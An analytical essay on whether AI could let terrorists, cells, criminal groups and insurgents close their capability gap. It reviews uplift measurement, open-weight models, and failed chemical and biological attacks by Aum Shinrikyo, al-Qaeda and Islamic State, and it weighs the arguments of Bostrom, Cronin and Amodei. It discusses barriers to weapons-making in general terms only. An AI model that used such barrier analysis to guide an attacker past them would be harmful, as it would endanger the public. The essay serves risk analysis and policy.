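# Non-state actors and advanced AI: will the capability gaps that hold back malign groups close?

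## What is the capability gap, and whom does it hold back?

A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's direction, such as a lone attacker, small cell, criminal gang or insurgent organisation. Many more of these actors have wanted to cause mass harm than have been able to. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of AI risk analysis, discusses the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky's idea that few or no people both know how to make a biological weapon and would want to use one. Attempts have occurred, but most have achieved little.

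A group's capability gap is the difference between the harm it wants to do and the harm it can do. Public safety has depended partly on that gap, as well as on police and intelligence services. The worry is that AI could close it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that AI will let terrorists carry out large attacks that only states could mount before. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, are more guarded. They accept that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but point out that lack of knowledge has seldom been a group's only obstacle. Groups also need materials, organisation and the ability to carry out a plan.

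Kempkey and colleagues write the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The capability gap lowers the success rate and the severity. It probably also lowers the attempt rate, since people who see no prospect of success tend to choose something easier. Because these factors multiply, total harm stays small if any one of them stays close to zero, even if the others grow. For example, an excellent plan makes little difference to a group that has no means of carrying it out.

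### Two gaps that the debate often merges

Discussions of AI and terrorism tend to conflate two capability gaps. The first, between actors, separates non-state groups from capable states, which have laboratories, trained staff and years to work. The second, between models, separates frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, from models that anyone can download and use without supervision.

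AI can narrow the gap between actors only if dangerous groups can use a sufficiently capable model. They could do so if freely available models become capable enough, or if the safeguards on restricted models fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, monitoring or checks on users. Theft is one way safeguards can fail, because someone who stole a restricted model could run it without supervision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Kempkey and colleagues make all their terrorism estimates conditional on groups gaining access, and decline to forecast when that will happen.

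Safety depends on whether available models reach the level that a harmful task requires, and they can do so while remaining well behind the frontier. If freely available models always trail the frontier by the same number of months, the gap never closes in the ordinary sense, but every dangerous ability that appears at the frontier still reaches the public after that delay.

### Closed and open-weight models

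A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. They determine how the model turns a request into an answer, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse them or cut a user off. Withdrawing access can stop nearly all use of a closed model. In June 2026, a US export control directive suspended access to Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had been using it and found that the share of their code submissions naming the model fell from 82% to under 1%.

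Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hosting site can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but copies remain on private machines. The developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version, and safeguards are much easier to remove from a model stored on the user's own computer.

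Developers release weights for good reasons. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an open release lets people who could not afford that adapt the model to a minority language or a medical speciality. It also lets hospitals and firms keep sensitive data in-house and outside researchers look for flaws. Bengio and colleagues note that these benefits may well outweigh the added risk if a model is too weak to be dangerous. But a developer has to judge this before release and cannot undo the release afterwards.

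### What each kind of actor lacks

Access to a capable model helps a group only if the model supplies what the group lacks, and groups lack different things. Much of the recent evidence on their resources comes from the *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing.

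Lone attackers need very little money. FATF reports that self-funded individuals carried out the vast majority of recent ethnically or racially motivated terrorist attacks, often spontaneously and with things they already owned. Wages, savings, benefits, help from relatives and petty crime cover the cost. Many governments report a shift towards simpler methods, with knives and vehicles replacing firearms. Lone attackers can easily keep their plans secret because their spending looks ordinary and they have no accomplices who might talk. Their aims vary, and many are inspired by an organisation they have never joined. Their main constraint is skill, meaning both knowledge and hands-on practice. Money would also become a constraint if they attempted something elaborate, since lone attacks are cheap partly because the attackers choose what they can afford and manage.

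A small cell pools the same kinds of income that a lone attacker lives on, and often shares the lone attacker's aims. Its members can divide the work, and one of them may have training that the others lack. But each new member is another person who may talk, or whose payments may catch a bank's attention. FATF treats unexplained cash deposits as a possible sign that a suspect who appears to act alone is working with a wider network. A cell small enough to stay hidden lacks a sufficient range of skills, and if it needs a specialist, it must expose itself to find one. A model offers some of the flexibility of a human adviser without letting another person into the secret, which Kempkey and colleagues see as one of the more plausible ways for AI to matter.

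Organised criminal groups have the money to buy skill. Criminals already sell one another phishing kits and ransomware platforms. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), this trade had significantly lowered the skill needed for cybercrime before AI threatened to lower it further. Criminal groups also pick up physical skills quickly. Figures cited by Kempkey and colleagues put drone attacks by Mexican cartels at 5 in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, and the know-how that spread came from people and involved no AI. Such groups want profit. Mass killing brings none and invites a crackdown, so they usually lack a motive to cause catastrophic harm. For the theft and extortion they do want to commit, they more often lack skilled labour. Their restraint is less reassuring than it looks, because a group can sell an ability it does not want to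 use, and FATF finds that terrorist financing and organised crime are converging.

Insurgent organisations that hold territory can raise money almost as a government does. FATF describes road taxes, customs duties, business levies and vehicle registration fees, and in some places captured arms depots and central bank reserves. These organisations spend much of that income on fighters' pay and sometimes on public works. They have manpower and combat experience, and they usually want to rule the people they live among. They have little secrecy, since an enemy with aircraft can generally find what they build. They struggle to get specialist staff, controlled materials and an undisturbed place to work, and an AI model can substitute only for the staff. These limits are clearest for nuclear weapons. A 2024 study by the US National Academies, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, concluded that terrorists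 would need a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself.

Insurgents also have reasons to hold back. Groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and legitimacy, and indiscriminate killing puts both at risk. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems themselves, also cites the risk of retaliation that could destroy the group. Greater capability does not remove either restraint, but it could matter a great deal to a group that already disregards them.

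Groups move between these kinds. When the Islamic State lost ground in Iraq and Syria, it lost much of its ability to send teams abroad, and it turned to urging followers elsewhere to attack on their own. The shortage that limited its operations changed from safe territory to skill among individual followers it didn't know.

### Uplift, and why a model's score does not measure it

Uplift is the extra ability a person or group gains from an AI system, compared with the other tools and information available to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software as the things to compare against. A model that repeats the contents of a library book gives no uplift to a person who can find and follow the book, even if the model's output is alarming.

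To measure uplift they recommend testing people with conventional tools, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system, all on the same tasks. Their main metric is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

so that U = 1 means no uplift and U = 5 means a fivefold improvement. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

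A medical trial shows that a model's own score can overstate how much it helps its user. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US general physicians cases modelled on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI raised the doctors' scores, but doctors with access still did worse than many AI systems working alone. Some never consulted the model, those who did exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and many left out sound recommendations it had given.

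In the same trial, however, if the doctors had adopted every recommendation the model made, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own answers. Busy doctors in a study are average users. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the relevant user in a harmful setting is a determined one, who may persist where the doctors stopped. The model's score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on uplift.

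Differences between two models' test scores need the same caution. During the suspension of Fable 5, most of the developers in Hua's study moved to a model that scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Access to the stronger model raised the share of submissions accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). More than 90% of submissions were accepted anyway, nearly always by the developer who wrote them, so a better model could not have raised the rate much. Harder tasks might have shown a clearer difference. Still, the result is evidence against reading a gap in test scores directly as a gap in what people can get done, including when comparing frontier and open-weight models.

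Users' impressions of how much AI helps them can't replace a trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is no guide to current models. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to discount a criminal's boast about what AI has done for him.

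The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. Bengio and colleagues describe the "marginal risk" of an open release as the risk it adds beyond existing models and other technologies. If evaluators compare each new model only with the last one, each increase in risk may look acceptable even as the increases add up to a large one. Comparing each model with search engines and books avoids this problem, but it credits the newest model with help that an older one could already give.

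### Relative and absolute uplift

Relative uplift is the ratio just described. Absolute uplift is the difference between how far a person or group gets with AI and how far they get without it. Whoever has the greater relative uplift can have the smaller absolute uplift. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from 0.1% to 1%, and a trained team's chance from 20% to 30%. The novice's relative uplift is tenfold and the team's is 1.5-fold, but the novice's absolute uplift is only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 10 for the team.

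Ratios are largest where the starting point is lowest. If a novice could not have done the task at all without the system, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the system has made a new capability possible. This sign is useful but crude, because the ratio is also infinite when the chance of success rises from zero to one in a million.

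Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, compare what different actors gain from AI. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but physical execution still holds them back. Organised groups can turn the same information into working capacity by pooling skills and equipment. States and groups with similar resources gain least relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement may matter more for specialists with good facilities.

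The number of people in each group complicates the ranking. In the invented example, if a thousand novices all tried, they would produce nine additional successes on average, while five trained teams would produce half of one. *AI Integrity* foresees a similar pattern in hacking, where many moderately skilled attackers might together pose threats that once required a state's resources, even if each campaign stayed cruder than a state's. But most novices never try, and a trained team's success would probably do far more damage. Which group deserves more attention depends on the kind of harm, and a trial on novices alone cannot answer that question. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also grades possible biological attackers, from novices up to moderately capable groups.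 The experts it draws on expect some AI capabilities to help even novices and others to help only people who already have considerable skill.

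## Why have terrorists so rarely succeeded with chemical or biological weapons?

To kill many people with a chemical or biological weapon, a group must do several difficult things: obtain the right material, make enough of it, keep it potent and spread it over people, all without the police noticing. Few groups have tried seriously. None of the best-documented attempts killed as many people as a lone gunman with a rifle has, even though those behind them had money, trained scientists, territory or a professional laboratory.

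### Aum Shinrikyo

The largest known chemical and biological weapons programme outside any government belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Shoko Asahara started as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and tens of thousands more in Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff statement, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), cites Japanese government estimates that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. The cult's "ministry" of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members. The chemist who led its nerve gas production is said to have joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

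Asahara at first taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. After the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election in 1990 and won almost no votes, he set out to cause the apocalypse.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the source of much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme. It draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. The cult began with a bacterial toxin. It produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid and sprayed large volumes from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two US naval bases, but nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult then turned to anthrax, which it sprayed in 1993 from the roof of a building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took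 samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. The programme would probably have failed even with a better strain. Bleek judges that the members would have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and would have spread it too crudely to make many other people ill. The head of the programme had trained as a virologist and had little practice with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

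Secrecy and bad management made these problems worse. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police would trace its orders, and Danzig and colleagues found that its secrecy cut it off from outside skills. Its leaders ran the projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, but even their occasional interventions set the cult back. When they arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Asahara eventually concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

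The cult's chemists did better than its biologists. They made sarin, a nerve agent, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, attributes 13 of the deaths and more than 5,500 injuries to the Tokyo attack. According to Danzig, the chemists did better because a properly trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, while someone growing living organisms cannot.

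Even this success was small for a group that had a billion dollars and attacked a packed subway. The cult also acted in a hurry. According to the Senate staff, it launched the attack because its recruits in the armed forces had warned it of an imminent police raid.

### Al-Qaeda and the 2001 letters

Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda had a government willing to shelter it, the Taliban in Afghanistan. While there, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, looked for a scientist to make an anthrax weapon. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* describes a search that concentrated on Pakistani microbiologists, one of whom wrote to al-Zawahiri about the work. Another recruit, Yazid Sufaat, was a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biology from a Californian university. According to Long War Journal (2008), the 9/11 Commission found that he spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory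 near Kandahar airport.

The effort harmed nobody. Harmouch (2026) writes that the two men obtained strains of the bacterium and that only the US invasion stopped them. The invasion did end the work, but that is weak evidence that the work was close to succeeding. Searchers found a laboratory still under construction. A few months of attempts by someone with an undergraduate degree were unlikely to produce a weapon, whereas Aum had worked for years with far more people.

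Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, someone else mailed anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested that finding.

If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had the organism, years of practice, an equipped laboratory and a legitimate reason to be in it, and he needed no accomplice who might talk. The letters still killed only five people, partly because the post is a poor way to reach a crowd. Nobody knows whether he wanted to kill more. The case suggests that a trained insider can avoid most of the barriers that defeated Aum Shinrikyo, but such a person also has the least need of an AI model's advice.

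### Islamic State

Islamic State came closest to having the resources of a state. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. US and Iraqi officials reported in 2015 that it was recruiting experts and had set up a branch for chemical weapons research, according to the Atlantic Council's *FACTBOX*. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) calls it the first non-state actor to develop a banned chemical warfare agent and combine it with a projectile.

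The group used chemical weapons dozens of times, against Iraqi and Kurdish forces among others, but the agent it made was weaker than the versions armies used in the First World War. American Security Today (2017) reported that analysts at the consultancy IHS Markit judged the weapons no deadlier than conventional ones and thought the group used them mainly for their psychological effect.

Military pressure then broke up the programme. Iraqi forces besieged Mosul, where the group made its weapons, and US-led airstrikes killed some of its experts. According to The Spokesman-Review's *IS chemical weapons capability degraded* (2017), IHS Markit recorded 13 alleged chemical attacks in Syria in the second half of 2016 and only one in the first part of 2017. Strack inferred from the decline that the group had no second production site, although US intelligence believed a new cell had formed in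 the Euphrates valley.

Islamic State may not have cared much about chemical weapons. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, observe that the group's propaganda, which advertised so much else, seemed not to mention chemical attacks. Its delivery methods did not noticeably improve either. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had learned faster. Binder and colleagues count about 20 chemical bombings by that group between October 2006 and June 2007. The early ones went badly, but by March 2007 one attack exposed as many as 300 civilians. Even then, according to the CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers, the deaths were caused by the explosions rather than the chemical.

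Comparing Islamic State with a rival in the Syrian war also points to motive. Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, found that both groups could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory justifications for them, but used chemical weapons differently. The ability to make a weapon is therefore a poor predictor of whether a group will rely on it.

### Which barrier decided each case

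The table shows the barrier that seems to have mattered most in each case. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing, not from written instructions. The last column assumes that an AI model gives excellent advice, whether or not any existing model could.

| Case | Resources | Casualties | Deciding barrier | Could advice from software supply what was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
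| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | About $1 billion; scientists with little practice in handling bacteria | None known | Tacit knowledge and materials, then delivery; secrecy made all of them worse | Partly. It could explain failures, but could not provide practice or materials |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | The same money; trained chemists | 20 dead, thousands ill | Delivery, with little time before a police raid | Partly. It could help with planning, but could not hold off the police |
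| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | Shelter in Afghanistan; a few recruits with scientific training | None | Organisation: few specialists, then no safe territory | Some of the expertise, none of the territory |
| 2001 letters | One government scientist, on the FBI's account | 5 dead | Delivery, or possibly motive | Very little. The suspect was already an expert |
| Islamic State, chemical | 30,000 fighters, tax income, a specialist branch | No deadlier than conventional weapons | Motive, quality of the product and loss of territory | Partly. It could improve the product, but not the motive or the security of the site |

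Naming one or two barriers per case simplifies the history. Aum's biological programme had so many faults that nobody can say which one made it fail, and a group that fixed one would have run into another.

Aum is nevertheless the most worrying case. It had money, buildings, patience and the will to kill on a huge scale, but it lacked, among other things, a competent adviser it could trust to keep its plans secret. Better advice would have helped al-Qaeda much less, because its laboratory was only half built. Well-funded groups with mediocre staff may therefore have the most to gain from an AI model.

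### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that advice would be enough even for a group like Aum. Her evidence comes largely from government programmes. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined the former American and Soviet programmes and found that having the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success. Her later book of the same name, which draws on interviews with scientists from both programmes, describes the work as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government invested.

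Her explanation begins with the individual scientist, who after doing a procedure hundreds of times makes small adjustments without thinking about them and so never writes them down. A newcomer following the same instructions gets a different result and cannot tell why. The usual remedy is to work beside someone who already has the skill.

No single person has all the skills that a weapon requires, so specialists have to share what they know and work together long enough to learn from mistakes. Management can help or ruin this collaboration. A covert group is badly placed for it because such groups tend to keep their members apart, avoid outside experts and abandon their laboratories when they fear a raid, and Aum did much of this.

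In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), she says that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into skill at making weapons. She also argues that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create new problems that people need new expertise to solve.

The historical part of this argument is strong. It explains why Aum's money bought so little, and it fits the contrast between the cult's biologists and its chemists. But governments wanted weapons that soldiers could store for years and use reliably in war. A terrorist group could accept a much less durable and reliable weapon, so the difficulties of state programmes probably overstate those a group would face.

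The claim about AI is less secure. Models in early 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the claim also depends on what tacit knowledge consists of. Some of it is merely unwritten, and an expert could explain it if asked the right question. The rest is manual skill that comes only with practice. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already helped to partly erode the barrier. A video can show a movement that a written protocol leaves out, and a model that answers questions about a failed experiment could go further, but neither gives a person practice. Experiments are needed to show how much of the tacit knowledge in real laboratory work is of each kind, and researchers have now run trials with novices.

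### Forecasts of mass-casualty attacks

Two earlier predictions of a terrorist catastrophe with these weapons did not come true. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American politicians and political scientists in the 1990s expected a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction forecast an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, traces that forecast to a standard story that advancing science steadily reduces the skill an attacker needs.

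In September 2026 Peter Bergen, a historian of al-Qaeda at the think tank New America, published an account of these overestimates and their consequences. After September 11 and the anthrax letters, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Intelligence that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist further alarmed the White House. The fear that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists then helped bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though he had none to pass on. The war and its aftermath killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians, and the insurgency that followed produced al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group behind the chemical bombings of 2006 and 2007. Bergen also lists plots in Britain, Germany and India involving a plant toxin, which none of the plotters managed to use.

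Bergen attributes terrorists' rare success with chemical and biological weapons to high barriers to entry, and thinks these barriers may now fall. Stanford scientists used an AI program to design new viruses and made 16 of them, none dangerous to people. Bergen takes this to show that biology and AI together open another route to biological agents. Bergen also thinks terrorists are often educated enough to understand such tools. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, Bergen and a colleague found that more than half had been to university, and that more than half of those had studied science or technology. Bergen adds that the current warnings come from AI industry leaders, whereas politicians led the earlier ones.

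The technical reason is the strongest, although the Stanford viruses came from specialists in a well-equipped laboratory, and Bergen accepts that such work is still highly complex. The figures on education are less persuasive, because engineering was the subject jihadists most often studied and Aum had plenty of graduates. The industry leaders giving warnings know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how terrorist groups work, which is what the old forecasts got wrong.

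Harmouch finds the same history more alarming, treating al-Qaeda's programme as a near miss, and also argues that the technical barriers are eroding. The disagreement is partly about what to infer from an unfinished project, so more facts about Kandahar might not settle it.

### Why groups prefer simple weapons, and how drones spread

Groups planning an attack have more practical concerns than which weapon could kill the most people, which the old forecasts tended to focus on. A weapon that fails wastes money and may expose the members, and a public failure embarrasses the organisation. Scholars' lists of the features that attract violent groups to a technology include low cost, simplicity, reliability, easy concealment and ready availability. Nobody has properly tested these lists, but they fit the record well. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA's bombs used a cheap pocket timer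 sold to remind motorists about their parking meters.

Simple weapons also kill more people than most chemical or biological ones have. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group murdered 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. In 2025 a man in New Orleans killed 14 with a truck, one more than died in the Tokyo subway attack. A group that can do this has little reason to spend years on a laboratory unless it wants to kill more people than guns and vehicles can. Aum did want that, but even it switched to chemical weapons when its biological ones failed.

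Groups do adopt new technology when it suits them. Small camera drones became a mass-market product around 2013. Islamic State was filming with them by 2014, and in October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq. By early 2017, about four years after the drones reached the mass market, the group was regularly using them to drop small munitions on troops around Mosul. The head of US special operations later described about 70 drones in the air there over a single 24-hour period. Mexican cartels took up drone attacks faster, within about two years.

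Drones spread quickly because manufacturers had already solved the difficult part, which was making them easy to fly. Flying a model aircraft once took long practice, but a camera drone's software keeps it steady, so a beginner can learn to fly it in an afternoon. Groups could also buy replacements, use the same drones for filming and see at once whether an attack had worked. Aum's biologists, by contrast, sprayed tons of liquid over Tokyo with no effect and did not learn why.

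The example complicates Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The need for tacit knowledge protected the public from amateur pilots until engineers built the skill into a product. A chatbot's advice differs from such a product because the user still has to do the work. A machine or commercial service that did the laboratory work itself would be much more like the drone, and the need for tacit knowledge would then offer far less protection.

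### What a few failures can prove

The failures show that, contrary to popular belief, money, university graduates and determination are not enough to make a biological weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) had already reached this conclusion, and a single well-documented case is sufficient to establish it.

They reveal much less about the odds. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons through the air or to weaponise anthrax: Aum's programme and the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass casualties. Suppose that every serious attempt has the same probability p of doing so, and that attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is then

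(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that two attempts both fail stays above 5% for any p up to about 78%, so two failures are statistically compatible with a weapon that works more often than not. Ten failures would lower that limit to about 26%, which is still much too high to be reassuring. To be confident that the true probability is low, we need to know why the attempts failed, and for Aum that evidence is fairly good.

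The attempts also differed greatly from one another. Aum was strange even for an apocalyptic cult, and Bleek attributes its failures about as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task. A more careful group might do better with the same resources. Aum also kept trying after each failure until it found a weapon that killed, so a failed attack can be a step towards a successful one.

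The known cases are also not a random sample, because groups that considered such weapons and quietly gave up have left little trace, and a competent group that is still preparing might leave little too. All of the cases described here predate capable AI models. They show how groups fared with books, search engines and whatever experts they could recruit, so they can serve as a baseline for measuring uplift from AI but are a poor guide to how large that uplift is.

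## Why might AI close the gap?

The argument that malign groups will do much better with AI than they have done without it has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of ability is the main thing holding them back.
3. AI can supply that ability.
4. These people will get access to AI that is good enough to supply it.
5. Defences will not keep pace.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true, and no single author has established them all. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what would follow if mass destruction became easy. That year Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, published *Power to the People*, a history of how weapons reach small groups. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in 2026.

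### Bostrom: what if mass destruction were easy?

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear research or confiscate the ingredients, but he expects that the secret would still get out and that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. Some would act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, and others to see what would happen.

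Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and is impossible to deter, which would mean over 8,000 people today. That figure is a judgement about how widely people vary, and no survey or case count supports it.

The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. Amodei worries most about biology for a similar reason.

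Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require. It could be one, a hundred or many thousands. If the threshold is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, halving the number of willing people crosses only about a third of one range, so in most cases enough of them would remain.

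He argues that if the ability to cause mass destruction becomes common enough, even very rare motives are enough to bring it about. He does not claim that a technology that would spread this ability so widely exists or is certain to come, and his leading real-world example is biotechnology. The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced that the world is moving that way. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson wrote that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage, but that nobody had produced a data series showing it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else.

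### Cronin: how weapons reach small groups

Cronin's history offers some evidence of that kind. She distinguishes closed technological revolutions, such as nuclear weapons and radar, in which governments or scientific elites control access to an invention, from open ones, in which anyone can buy it and find new uses for it. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, a short statement of the book's argument, she dates the present open revolution to about 1993, when the US government began deliberately sharing technologies it had paid to develop.

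Dynamite is her model of an open technology. Alfred Nobel intended it for industry, but imitators soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to restrict an explosive that railway and mining companies wanted. Armies found it too unstable for artillery, so revolutionaries in Russia, Ireland and elsewhere were ahead of them in using it. The Kalashnikov rifle began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union kept it even from its North Korean allies during the Korean War, then supplied it to friendly states, several of which began making their own.

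Cronin uses a rise in rebel victories to show the effect. Rebels defeated state forces in 35% of conflicts between 1900 and 1949, and in 55% after 1950 (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021, in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews with a reply by Cronin). She presents the rifle as one cause among several. Hanson asked for a trend, and this is one, but it measures who won wars and does not show how many people a small group could kill.

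Cronin derives her lethal empowerment theory from these cases. It predicts that violent groups will take up technologies that are cheap, simple and on general sale. Broekaert and Clarke add that such technologies tend to arrive in clusters and reinforce one another. They apply the theory to the New Orleans truck attacker, who had used smart glasses to scout the area. Cronin thinks small groups can now mobilise people, project power at a distance and make complex systems work together, all of which once took a national army.

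Dynamite and the Kalashnikov are exceptional successes, so they cannot show how often a promising technology ends up arming anyone. Cronin replies that her book also examines explosives that failed to spread, such as guncotton. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, points out that the features that make a technology attractive to violent groups also make it useful to everyone else, so those features give governments little help in deciding what to restrict.

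Cronin's theory supports the premise about access better than the one about ability, because a chatbot's user still has to do most of the work, unlike the user of a rifle or a camera drone. According to the reviewer Jennifer Spindel, Cronin thought non-state actors were unlikely to get full artificial intelligence and would use partly autonomous systems instead. But capable open-weight models are now free to download.

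### Amodei: ability and motive rarely meet

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins with an idea from an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote some 25 years earlier: large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, so the public is fairly safe as long as few people have the ability. Amodei adds that people who have one may be less likely than average to have the other.

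He argues that someone who could release a plague today is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill strangers, and a disturbed loner who may want to seldom has the discipline to become a molecular biologist. Exceptions such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, become famous because they are unusual.

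AI could break this link by giving the loner the skill without the years of training. Amodei is more concerned about a model that guides an average person through a long process than about one that recites facts. The first kind might help for weeks or months whenever something goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer.

Bergen cites a study of well-educated jihadists that seems to count against Amodei's claim. Amodei replies that if an attack demands high ability, the people who succeed at it will be able, even if most people who would like to do it are not. This is a fair reply, because the study covered only people behind major attacks. But it also means that data on successful terrorists cannot confirm his claim. To test it, researchers would have to compare the abilities of failed and would-be attackers with those of the general population.

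The claim also fits individuals better than organisations, which can bring motive and ability together by recruiting. At Aum Shinrikyo, Asahara had the motive and recruited chemists who had the ability. AI would probably matter less to a group that can already attract specialists than to a person who has no expert to ask.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose 800 people worldwide would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could. That is one person in ten million, a tenth of the share Bostrom finds plausible. Suppose also that one person in 100,000 is able to do it, and that willing people are as likely to be able as anyone else. Then

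expected able attackers = willing people × share of them who are able = 800 × 1/100,000 = 0.008

This amounts to less than a 1% chance that at least one such person exists. If AI raises the able share to 1 in 100, the expected number rises a thousandfold to 8, even though nobody has become more violent, and the chance that there are none falls to about 0.03%. Halving the number of willing people would then still leave four able attackers on average and a 98% chance of at least one, which illustrates Bostrom's point about motives.

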